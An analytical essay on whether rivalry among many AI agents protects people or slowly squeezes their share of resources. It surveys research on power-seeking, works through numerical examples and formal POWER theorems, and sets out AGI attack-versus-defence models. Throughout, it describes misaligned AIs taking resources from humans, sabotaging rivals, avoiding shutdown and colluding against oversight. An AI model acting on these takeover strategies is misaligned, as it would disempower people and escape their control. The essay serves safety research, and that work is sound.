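# Does competition among many AI agents for finite resources protect humans or squeeze them?

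## What is the disagreement about?

The disagreement is about what happens to people when many artificial intelligence (AI) agents of similar strength compete for the same limited resources. Much of the writing on risks from advanced AI considers a single very powerful system instead. One side argues that rivalry among the agents protects people, because no agent can get far enough ahead of the others to dominate. The other side argues that it squeezes people, because they lose something to every agent at once. Both sides assume that each agent has a slight tendency to gather resources, whatever else it does.

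### Agents that gather resources

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an AI agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A large language model on its own fits this definition poorly, but it fits better once a developer builds it into a larger program. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model plans how to achieve it, and the program carries out the plan and feeds the results back so that the model can adjust the plan. Researchers call such a system a language agent.

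Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to acquire both, though neither is part of its goal. If others hold these resources, it has a reason to get them by trade, manipulation or theft. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) will find many of the same means useful, including resources. Power-seeking, in this sense, is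 choosing actions because they bring resources or options useful for many goals.

Philosophers dispute how widely the thesis applies. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have, but does not count power-seeking among the convergent means. Tarsney defends a core of the thesis but argues that it may predict little, because anyone who does not know an agent's final goals will often be unable to rank its options by the power they give. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom also allowed that an agent competing with others of similar strength may gain too little from acquiring more resources to justify the effort. These qualifications matter most when many rivals are evenly matched, because none of them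 has much chance of near-absolute power.

The two arguments about rivalry are compatible with that, because they need only mild power-seekers. These agents have a slight, limited tendency to gather resources, but would not sacrifice everything else to maximise them. Bostrom describes something close to one, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is less useful than the last, so the agent continues only while it has nothing better to do and can use the resources without giving up anything that matters to it.

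The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also emphasizes the downsides of seeking power. In a February 2025 essay, he argues that whether an AI system would actually seek power depends not only on having some incentive, but also on how much it values what it would gain, how it regards the steps along the way, how bad failure would be, and how good the ordinary alternative is. By that reasoning, a slight tendency to seek power would rarely justify trying to seize control of a country, but it could easily justify pursuing a small gain at low risk, such as outbidding someone for a block of electricity.

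AI agents can compete for electricity, computer chips, land, money and human attention, since an hour that a person gives to one agent's messages is unavailable to the others. Some of these supplies can grow, but Beren Millidge points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that extra computing power, electricity and hardware arrive over months and years. Over shorter periods, the competitors divide a nearly fixed total. Game theorists call this kind of contest a constant-sum game, because the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, so one player's gain is a loss to others. The human share is the part of the resource that humans control or can use.

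Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligent AI shapes the future and multipolar if several do, whether they cooperate or fight. The terms also apply to weaker systems, depending on whether one dominates or several of comparable strength coexist. Multipolar outcomes vary widely. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs from a world with an almost unlimited number of them, in which AIs might copy themselves until they reach the limits of the energy supply.

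### The two arguments

The protection argument borrows the idea of a balance of power from the study of states. Such a balance exists when rivals resist any one of them that grows strong enough to dominate. Applied to AI agents, the argument runs:

1. Many AI agents of comparable strength compete for a finite resource.
2. An agent that came to dominate could block the goals of all the others.
3. So the others resist any agent that grows too strong.
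4. So no agent dominates.
5. Only an agent that dominates could do humans serious harm.
6. So humans are safe.

The argument's fifth premise, a claim about what endangers humans, is easy to overlook but necessary, because no conclusion about humans follows from the absence of a dominant agent alone.

According to the squeeze argument, that fifth premise is false because humans are bystanders, who hold or need the contested resource but do not compete for it on the same terms as the contenders.

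1. Many AI agents of comparable strength compete for a finite resource, and humans hold part of it.
2. Humans are bystanders, who cannot outbid or punish an agent as another agent could.
3. So a unit taken from humans costs an agent less than a unit taken from a rival.
4. A small gain at human expense makes no agent dominant, so its rivals have little reason to resist it.
5. So each agent takes a little from humans.
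6. The losses add up, and the human share shrinks although no agent dominates.

"Taking" can include buying. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives the case of AI systems that outbid humans for land, energy and materials, which leaves people with less without theft or war. The squeeze also doesn't require collusion, meaning agreed or tacit coordination among supposed rivals at the expense of others. Carlsmith distinguishes coordinated power-seeking, in which AI systems work together, from uncoordinated power-seeking, in which each acts on its own. The squeeze is uncoordinated, so anyone who predicts it has to answer a question Carlsmith raises about that kind of power-seeking, which is why so many agents would all act against human interests within the same period. If they do so years apart, humans have time to correct one before the next begins.

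Competition itself may be part of the explanation. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) describes a company that could switch to a less dangerous pesticide that costs more. It would lose business to a seller with the cheaper pesticide, and farmers would still use the dangerous one. Similarly, if one AI agent left a plot of land to humans, another agent might take it. AI Impacts also lists reasons to doubt the argument, including that AI could ease such problems as well as worsen them, and that it is not obvious the damage would be large enough to threaten humanity's existence.

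Rivalry might also give an agent another reason to act against humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers two misaligned AIs, systems whose goals differ from what humans intended, and suggests that one might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other. It also mentions that humans could instead play the two off against each other, but doesn't work out either possibility in detail.

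The premise that humans are bystanders may be wrong, since people may have something the agents need. In Mohseni's model, AIs that benefit from human cooperation bid against one another for it. The bidding raises the human share of output, but only up to the fraction that the cooperation adds. If an AI alone would produce 80 percent of what it produces with human help, competition can raise the human share to at most 20 percent. This limit falls towards zero as AIs come to need people less, however many AIs are bidding.

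Reviewing an earlier report by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, Aschenbrenner (2021) objected in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that misaligned agents, like nations and companies, hold one another in check. Carlsmith replied that a single AI system taking over the world is different from humans losing power to a set of AI systems that go on competing among themselves. He noted that no single human has taken over the world, and human institutions do restrain one another, yet chimpanzees remain disempowered relative to humans as a whole. He also imagined a world of very powerful, evenly matched AI systems, each maximising clicks on a different website. They keep one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them, and the world ends up arranged around clicks.

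The chimpanzee comparison depends on humans falling very far behind, and the two men disagreed mainly about whether that would happen. Aschenbrenner expected people to have plenty of other capable AI systems on their side. Carlsmith doubted that those systems would be strong enough, or that people could control them well enough.

### Three claims and a sum

Carlsmith's distinction becomes sharper with numbers attached. The phrase "competition keeps the agents in check" can mean any of three things:

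- **No dominance:** no single agent gets most of the resource.
- **Limited total:** all agents together take no more than a limited amount.
- **Safe share:** humans keep as much of the resource as they need.

Suppose humans start with all 100 units of a resource, and rivalry among 30 AI agents works perfectly. Whenever one agent tries to hold more than 3 units, the others stop it. No agent dominates, but together the 30 can still take 90 units and leave humans with 10.

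If each of *N* agents can hold at most *c* units out of 100, humans can count on keeping only 100 − *Nc*. With a cap of 3 units, that guarantee vanishes at 34 agents. To guarantee humans 40 units, the cap on each agent must be no higher than 60/*N*, which is 2 units for 30 agents and 1 unit for 60. The protection argument gives no reason for the cap to fall as the number of agents rises. Rivals stop an agent because it threatens them, and an agent with 3 units is no more threatening when there are 60 agents than when there are 30. If agents can copy themselves, *N* may soon rise.

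| Case | Largest agent | All agents together | Left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 agents take 3 units each | 3 | 90 | 10 |
| 30 agents take 1 unit each | 1 | 30 | 70 |
| One agent takes 60 units | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 agents take 1 unit each, and their fighting ruins 50 more | 1 | 30 | 20 |

The agents could take at most 90 units. Mild power-seekers might well stop at 1 unit each, but then humans would keep more because the agents are mild, not because they compete. The case of the lone agent is also a problem for the protection argument, because that agent dominates and yet humans have 40 units left, four times as much as in the first case. A defender of the argument would answer that nobody can stop the lone agent from taking those 40 units later. That is a fair reply and the best reason to care about dominance, but it doesn't show that preventing dominance limits the total that agents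 take.

The last case shows that limiting the agents' total does not guarantee humans a safe share. The agents hold only 30 units, but humans cannot use the other 70. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think multipolar outcomes are safer for humanity on balance, but they concede that people could become civilian casualties of lasting conflict among AI systems. Peaceful activity can also harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) extends its model of an AI that steals from humans to one that only pollutes, because pollution lowers the value of what people own and nobody compensates them.

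### A smaller share of a larger total

All these sums assume a fixed total of 100. If the total grows, the human share can fall (a relative loss) without leaving humans with less than before (an absolute loss). For example, if humans hold 60 of 100 units, and the total then rises to 1,000 while their share drops to 10 percent, they end up with 100 units. They would have less than they started with only if their share fell below 6 percent.

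Mohseni adds that how much people can do with a unit of the resource may also change. In the model, humans who hold a fraction *x* of the resource get a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resource is in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything (*x* = 1) at productivity 1, for a payoff of about 0.63. After AI, they are as well off as before when *sx* = 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes each unit ten times as productive for them, a tenth of the resource is enough.

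By that measure, the 30 agents in the first case do humans no absolute harm if *s* is 10, because they leave humans 10 of the 100 units. A thirty-first agent that took as much as each of the others would cut the remainder to 7 units and the payoff to about 0.50.

Growth therefore means that a small share of the economy's resources would be enough to satisfy humans, and Mohseni accepts this. But growth gives an AI system no reason to leave humans even that share if it neither needs them nor cares about them. Some things people need also don't grow along with the economy. Technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person requires only so far, while an agent with an open-ended goal can use whatever it gets. A town could have far more computing power than it has today and no longer be able to afford the fields around it.

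## Why might rival AI agents keep one another in check?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that many powerful AIs are safer for people than one, even if those AIs seek power. They use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that can plan, that understand what power would bring them and that seek it. They also assume that these systems improve themselves whenever they can, so any survivors eventually become superintelligent.

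### One AI or a hundred

Suppose each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AGIs survives instead, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in the second case.

On average, though, aligned AIs hold 10 percent of the power in both cases. With a single AI, their share is either all or nothing, while in a large population it is reliably about a tenth. The population is therefore better only if a tenth is enough to do people some good. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs are aligned, but they don't estimate how large it must be.

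The answer makes an enormous difference. Take 100 equally strong AIs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned:

| Aligned AIs needed to keep people safe | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

A single AI has a 10 percent chance of being an advocate for people, so a population of AIs is safer than a single AI if people need 14 or fewer advocates, and more dangerous if they need 15 or more.

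A defender could also argue that a small but secure share is worth more than a gamble on everything. Mohseni's payoff formula, 1 − e^(−*sx*), supports this. With productivity *s* at 1, a guaranteed tenth of the resource gives people a payoff of 0.095, while a 10 percent chance of getting all of it is worth 0.063 on average. If AI makes each unit ten times as productive, the guaranteed tenth is worth 0.63 and the gamble only 0.10. Even a guaranteed share of just over 1 percent would then beat the gamble. But the ten advocates would have to hold that share for people against 90 other AIs, and the thought experiment includes no explanation of how they could.

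It also matters whether the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. If developers train all 100 with the same flawed method, all of them may turn out misaligned, and the outcome again depends on a single chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a more varied population is harder for one attacker to defeat but may also be harder to align, because a method that works on one AI may fail on another. They add that the extra constraints of alignment could make aligned AIs slightly less capable. In that case, an aligned tenth of the AIs would have less than a tenth of the power.

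People might still have influence even if few AIs were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining an alliance. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adds that even hostile AIs might protect people for selfish reasons. If one AI tried to exterminate humanity, another might intervene to keep its rival from growing stronger. Humans could also recover some of their strength while the AIs fought one another.

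This reasoning is most convincing for catastrophes, because an AI that seized everything people owned would become noticeably more dangerous to its rivals, unlike one that took only a little. The comparison with small states is also limited, because a small state can offer its allies something, such as territory or a vote, and people might have nothing comparable.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their judgement tentative. They accept that a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer if long wars among AIs, with human casualties, are likely enough.

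### A race between attack and defence

A population of AIs can protect people only if the first AGI doesn't eliminate the others early on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine that danger with their Lag-Attack-Defense model. The simplest version has two AGIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second builds a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, and always fails against one that has. The model uses four lengths of time:

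- **Takeoff time** is how long an AGI takes, after coming into existence, to start acting freely and become able to plan an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time** is how long after the first AGI the second one begins its takeoff.
- **Attack time** is how long an AGI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

The first AGI can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Both have the same takeoff time, so it cancels out. The first AGI wins if

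attack time < lag time + defence time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give sample values that work well as days. In one case the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. Since 6 is less than 63, the first AGI wins. In another case the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. Since 30 is more than 18, the second AGI survives. With a takeoff time of 100 days, the calendar looks like this:

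| | 60-day lag | 15-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| First AGI begins takeoff | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Second AGI begins takeoff | Day 60 | Day 15 |
| First AGI can strike | Day 106 | Day 130 |
| Second AGI's defence is ready | Day 163 | Day 118 |
| Result | One AGI remains | Both remain |

If these times vary randomly by a few days, the first AGI is still almost certain to win in the first case but has only about a 0.3 percent chance in the second.

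The attacker has the advantage in the model, because a defender that works just as fast still finishes later by the length of the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue, provisionally, that defences will take longer than attacks, at least when neither side has invested much. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if they found the same one. The advantage may shift once the defender has the resources to find and fix nearly all of its flaws. In one illustration, where the lag is months and attacks and defences take days, they put the chance that a single AGI wins at 92 percent or more. They think a world of many AIs would be safer, but their model gives little assurance that such a world will come about on its own.

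An AGI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a later version of the model, it attacks only if

*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking,

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more than leaving a rival alone, so they predict that an AGI in the lead would almost always attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty.

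Mild power-seekers would need better odds before attacking. If failure is worth 0 and peace is worth 50, an agent that values victory at 1,000 attacks when its chance of success is above 5 percent, while one that values victory at 55 needs a chance above 91 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly recommend designing AGIs to value having the world to themselves only a little more than sharing it. Such agents would mostly leave one another alone because of their mildness rather than their rivalry.

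Having more rivals also discourages an AGI from attacking. An AGI that wants to dominate has to defeat every rival. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of beating each one, it has about an 11 percent chance of beating all ten in a group of ten. Its real chance would be lower, because it would have to divide its resources among ten attacks. If the attack failed, more rivals could punish it, for example by refusing to trade. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has a strong reason to build a defence first, since another AGI may already be preparing to attack.

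Shortages can also help the defender. In another of their examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one day. If both AGIs have fewer resources and each task takes 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75. The lag is still 51 days, so the rival is ready after 126 days, before the attack is complete. This is a point in favour of competition for finite resources, although it concerns the safety of the second AGI, not of people.

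Increasing the number of AGIs also has drawbacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that more projects would make it harder for humanity to decide against building dangerous systems, or to detect and disable them. For superintelligent AIs that remain under human control, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* favors a small number, such as a handful held by a few governments.

Humans don't appear in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against treating them as the defender, because people have no takeoff or lag time, and because an attempt to disempower humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's law, humans and AIs would each do best to disable the other, whatever the other did, and propose giving AIs certain legal rights as a remedy.

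The model also assumes that AGIs can't make deals, since each could lie about its strength and break its promises. If they could make deals, more of them might survive, but the deals could also come at humans' expense.

### Why a leader might not pull away

A long lead is dangerous because the leading AI can use the time to improve itself. Beren Millidge argues that the danger depends on how many times the leader could double its abilities before its rivals catch up. Millidge notes that training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so an AI with a six-month lead could train only one or two successors in that time. The gains also seem to diminish, since developers have had to double their resources for each fixed reduction in a language model's prediction errors. A faster way to self-improve without retraining would weaken this argument, and Millidge is unsure how far such a method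 could go.

The leader would then have to turn greater intelligence into control before its rivals caught up. Winning elections or buying up all the computing power would probably take too long. The fastest route might be to break into rivals' computers and sabotage their training. Millidge suspects that a superintelligent AI would be very good at this, but thinks that cybersecurity generally favours the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead think it favours the attacker when investment is small. Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage could determine whether the leader succeeds.

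Even without a sudden victory, a leading AI might grow a little faster each year until nobody could resist it. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as Civilization, in which a larger empire has more land and people, so it grows faster. But when several humans play, they notice who is ahead and join forces against that player. Millidge argues in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that being more powerful than any one rival is very different from being more powerful than all of them combined. An AI three times as strong as each of nine rivals could beat any one of them, but four of them together would be stronger.

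AIs might be better than human empires at holding on to a lead. A ruler who wanted to conquer a province had to send a general, who might then seize power, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. Millidge also considers whether AIs might merge into larger and larger minds until only one is left. Millidge leans towards a long period with several powerful AIs, but warns against confidence in any such prediction.

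Some of the rival AIs would probably be dangerous. Millidge compares them to criminals, who make up a significant part of the human population but don't usually destroy the societies they live in. If enough AIs are aligned, and attacking isn't much easier than defending, the aligned AIs can contain a rogue AI and shut it down.

That comparison doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, where only 10 percent of AIs are aligned and the other 90 percent would be the criminals. Millidge's argument works only if a large share of AIs are aligned. A world without a dominant AI could help produce that share, because developers who failed to align the first AGI could learn from their mistakes and try again with the second and third. They might also have better tools by then. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects people to have more sophisticated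 ways to detect and restrain harmful AI behaviour, some of them using AI.

Having many AIs can also limit the damage when a well-meaning one makes a mistake. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* describes an AI that is supposed to make people happy and decides to keep them drugged. Nobody could stop it if it ruled alone, but rival AIs could intervene and help repair the damage.

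Millidge points out that safety measures that keep a misaligned AI from overpowering people may also keep an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals. These measures could therefore help create a world of many AIs, which might be more dangerous than a world with one aligned AI. The many AIs would not necessarily include people in their coalitions. In the talk, Millidge describes humans as sidelined, unable to communicate as fast as the AIs do, and suggests connecting human brains to computers so they could take part. Competition might also favour AIs that devote no resources to humans, even if most AIs were aligned at first.

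### Rewards for exposing a rival

A coalition forms against an AI that threatens to dominate, but the squeeze on humans consists of much smaller offences. A proposal by David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, could give rivals a reason to respond to those too. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), Brin argues that AIs will soon be too fast for humans to catch them cheating or lying, but that other AIs could still catch them. He proposes that people reward AIs for exposing one another's misconduct, perhaps with extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

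When an AI can split into countless copies, it isn't obvious which one to reward or punish. Brin therefore wants AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each AI above a certain level of ability would have a registered identity and keep a core part of itself in a particular piece of hardware, though it could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and other AIs could check that identity and refuse to do business with any AI that lacked one. Less capable AIs would need a more capable one to vouch for them. Brin expects such refusals to spread faster than any legislature could pass laws.

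Rewarding agents for reporting one another could help protect people from the squeeze. If an agent takes one unit of a resource from people and a rival reports it, the offender has to return the unit and give the rival two more. People get back what they lost, and the rival gains from reporting a theft that did it no harm. The offender gains one unit if the theft goes unreported and loses two if it is reported, so stealing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a report is below one in three. With this reward, a slight tendency to gather resources would lead agents to watch one another for thefts from people.

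AIs can keep one another in check by reporting offenses only if someone can judge the reports and punish the offender. Brin says that he won't define the courts or police procedures for AIs. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI* (2023), he agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees. Human referees would need enough power over the AIs to enforce their decisions, and according to the squeeze argument, humans will lose that power. The AIs might also agree not to report one another.

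Such a system would have even more trouble with lawful competition. An AI that outbids a town for electricity has not necessarily done anything wrong. Brin doesn't want people to define misconduct in advance, so they could later count such a purchase as misconduct. But that would limit how much AIs may buy, and rivals that wanted electricity themselves might not be eager to help enforce the limit.

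Brin's main evidence is historical. He argues that markets, science, democracy, courts and sports make powerful people compete under rules that reduce cheating, and in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026) he calls this the only method that has ever tamed human predators. But in those settings ordinary people could often vote, testify or take their money elsewhere, so rivalry among the powerful was not their only protection. Brin also says he doesn't know whether his plan for AIs will work.

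### Rivalries that did not last

Brin's courts and markets are rivalries that lasted long enough to be studied. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* also argues from a general tendency to settle into stable relationships. It lists mutual benefit, conflict avoidance and indifference as the usual results, and offers them as alternatives to Bostrom's story of sparrows that try to raise an owl as their servant.

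This kind of evidence is open to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that survive. Suppose 100 groups of competitors form and 80 soon collapse. Someone who looks later will find 20 stable groups and may conclude that competition usually leads to stability. The same error can occur within a single group, because the competitors that remain are the ones that found a place in it.

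Many species have not survived contests with others. After people introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria, hundreds of species of small fish called cichlids disappeared. On Guam, the introduced brown tree snake wiped out most of the native forest birds. Most new companies fail too. AI agents would be newcomers like the perch and the snake, and people have no record of how earlier contests among such agents turned out.

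A defender can answer that a known mechanism produces balance, so the case for it does not rest only on surviving examples. Millidge describes this mechanism, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. When one species becomes very common, others gain more by evolving ways to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge sees this as the biological counterpart of a coalition against a leader, and uses it to explain why the ocean contains many kinds of plankton instead of only one.

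However, the mechanism takes time. Guam's birds had no time to evolve defences before the snake killed most of them. Similarly, the second AGI in the 60-day case would eventually have had a defence but was attacked first. Frequency-dependent selection also preserves variety without protecting any particular species, so the ocean can remain full of different plankton while individual species die out.

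Unlike birds, people can prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that engineers find and fix weaknesses in an AI's software before it begins to act on its own, which would shorten its defence time. Some competitors may also fail without harming anyone else. Customers can benefit from competition among companies even though most of the companies fail, but customers have money that the companies want.

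Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". Interactions among many systems would be so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help people. But a single system would have absolute power over humanity, and the temptation to abuse that power would be great.

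## What do formal results about power say once there is more than one agent?

Writers on both sides of the dispute talk about agents gaining power and people losing it, and a few researchers have expressed these ideas mathematically. Most of their results concern a single agent, so they are hard to apply to a dispute about many. One theorem and a handful of small experiments cover more than one agent.

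### Measuring one agent's power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with most goals. Someone in handcuffs has little power because most goals are out of reach. The paper's formal measure of power is called POWER.

The measure applies to a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, which represents a goal, gives each state a number. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum, in which a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. When *γ* is 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value, and when it is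 close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

For a single reward function *R*, let *V*(*s*, *γ*) be the most that an agent starting in state *s* can expect to collect. POWER averages this over all the reward functions that the agent might have:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

E stands for the average. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did nothing to bring about. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

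In the essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner illustrates the measure with an agent that can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and then sticks with its choice forever. Each option has a random reward between 0 and 1. With only one option, the agent's POWER is 1/2. With all three, it takes the best one, whose reward averages 3/4, so its POWER is 3/4. With *n* options, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so every extra option adds POWER, but less than the one before.

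An action seeks power relative to another if it leads to states with more POWER. A thief who steals millions and then burns the money has sought power and then given it up. Whether an action seeks power also depends on the time horizon. If one roommate chooses tonight's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will both live next year, the one who chooses the shop gains POWER only in the short term.

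### What the original theorems prove

Suppose the agent can eat candy now, or wait and choose later between chocolate and a hug. If it cares enough about the future, waiting is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. If one of the three treats has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0, there are three possible reward functions, and in two of them the agent has to wait to get the best treat.

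Turner and colleagues generalise this kind of counting. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many shuffled versions favour each choice. Suppose state A offers a copy of every option that state B offers, and perhaps more. Then at least as many versions give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A. If two actions lead to separate regions, moving to the region with more options is optimal for at least as many versions as moving to the other. An agent that shuts down remains in one state forever, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

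These theorems describe tendencies across goals, and they have exceptions. In one of Turner's examples, the rewards follow a lopsided distribution and a dead end has about a 91 percent chance of being the best choice.

The proofs also assume an agent that always acts optimally, and they treat everyone else as part of the environment. In Turner's tic-tac-toe example, the opponent follows a fixed rule, so its replies are part of how the board changes. In one position, only one move continues the game. That move has a 50 percent chance of being optimal, while each move that ends the game has a 10 percent chance.

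Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gain power by "accumulating resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their theorems don't establish this, because nobody else in the model has goals or anything to lose.

### Adding other players

When several agents act at once, how well each can do depends on what the others do. Someone working on a team project can get the best possible result if their teammates carry out their every wish, but can achieve very little if their teammates sabotage the work. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Stavrianos worked with Turner to build this dependence into the definition of power.

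The setting is a Bayesian game. Each player privately learns its own goal, which chance has picked from a known range of possibilities. All the players then choose their actions at the same time, and each receives a reward that depends on its goal and on everyone's actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action once the player knows its goal. For a given set of strategies,

POWER of a player = E[max *f*(*t*, *a*)]

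where *t* is the player's goal, *a* is its action, and *f* is the reward it can expect from that action if nobody else changes strategy. The player takes the best action for each goal, and the formula averages over the goals. The player's own strategy doesn't appear in it, because POWER measures what a player could get, whether or not it does.

The theorem concerns constant-sum games. If the rewards total *c*, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*. It adds up to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof is short:

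1. The best reward a player could expect is at least as large as the reward it actually expects.
2. So the sum of all the players' POWER is at least the sum of the rewards they actually expect.
3. In a constant-sum game, those rewards add up to *c*.
4. The two sums are equal only if every player is already doing as well as it can against the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

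Any excess over *c* is therefore the sum of the gains that players are passing up. Two chess beginners can both have the power to win, even though only one of them will, because either could beat the other by playing perfectly. In the discussion after the post, Turner recalled expecting total power to always be constant and not believing the theorem at first.

### A worked example with 12 units

Suppose two AIs and a human each hold 4 units of a 12-unit resource. The human can take 2 units from any AI that isn't guarding its share, but never tries to. Each player's only goal is to have as many units as possible, so there is no averaging over goals to do.

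If neither AI guards, the human could have 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 units, so the human's POWER is 8. Each AI's POWER is 4, because guarding gains it nothing while the human leaves its units alone. The sum is 16, which exceeds the total by the 4 units that the human could take but doesn't. Those 4 units count twice, once for the AIs that hold them and once for the human who could take them.

| AIs that guard | Human's POWER | Each AI's POWER | Sum |
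|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| One | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 12 |

No units change hands in any of these cases. The human ends up with 4 every time and loses only the opportunity to take more.

Rivalry could lead the AIs to start guarding their units. They have no need to guard against a human who never tries to take any. But if each AI could also take 2 units from the other, both would have a reason to guard, and the same guards would keep the human out. The human would still have 4 units, which is a fair point in favor of the protection argument, but people would have lost a way to take resources back from an AI that had gathered too many.

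Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the same discussion that this measure gives the players more total power when they all play worse. He suggested measuring each player's power as a fraction of the total instead. In the example, the human's fraction falls from a half (8 of 16) to a third (4 of 12) when both AIs guard. Turner thought it misleading to force the total to stay constant, because a player really does have fewer mistakes to exploit when opponents play better.

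The human's share depends on how the players divide *c*, which the theorem doesn't determine. Suppose instead that each AI can take 2 units from the human, who has no way to guard, while both AIs guard their own. While the AIs hold back, their POWER is 6 each and the human's is 4, for a sum of 16. Once they play well, they take the units, leaving each AI with 6 and the human with none, and the players' POWER again adds up to 12.

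This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the one where everyone keeps 4 units. A game in which one AI holds all 12 units and nobody can take any back is also at an equilibrium. A player with no useful action is always doing as well as it can, so the theorem guarantees it nothing. Since each player's POWER at an equilibrium equals its expected reward, asking who has POWER is the same as asking who gets the resource.

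### Between shared goals and pure conflict

Constant-sum games are one extreme, and games in which everyone wants the same thing are the other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who all like the same toppings and would go along with anything one of them suggested. Each could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order without reducing the others' power. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way.

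Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, each can have as much POWER as in its best case. Between this case and constant-sum games, Stavrianos expects power-scarcity, meaning that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, but calls this a conjecture. Tarsney also leaves open when agents that seek power for themselves will seek to disempower others.

For AI agents and people, the theorem therefore fits best over short periods, while the supply of a resource is nearly fixed.

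### A human and an AI on a grid

Harris and Suo studied the cases in between using simulations, which they describe in *Instrumental convergence* (2022) and two earlier posts. Two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI, move around a small grid. The human first learns the best way to pursue each of many possible goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it. They chose this order because a powerful AI might learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still by comparison.

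They also changed the definition of POWER for the human. It now measures how well the human's old behaviour works once the AI has adapted to it, rather than the best the human could do. A human who could adapt in turn would do at least as well against the same AI, and perhaps much better.

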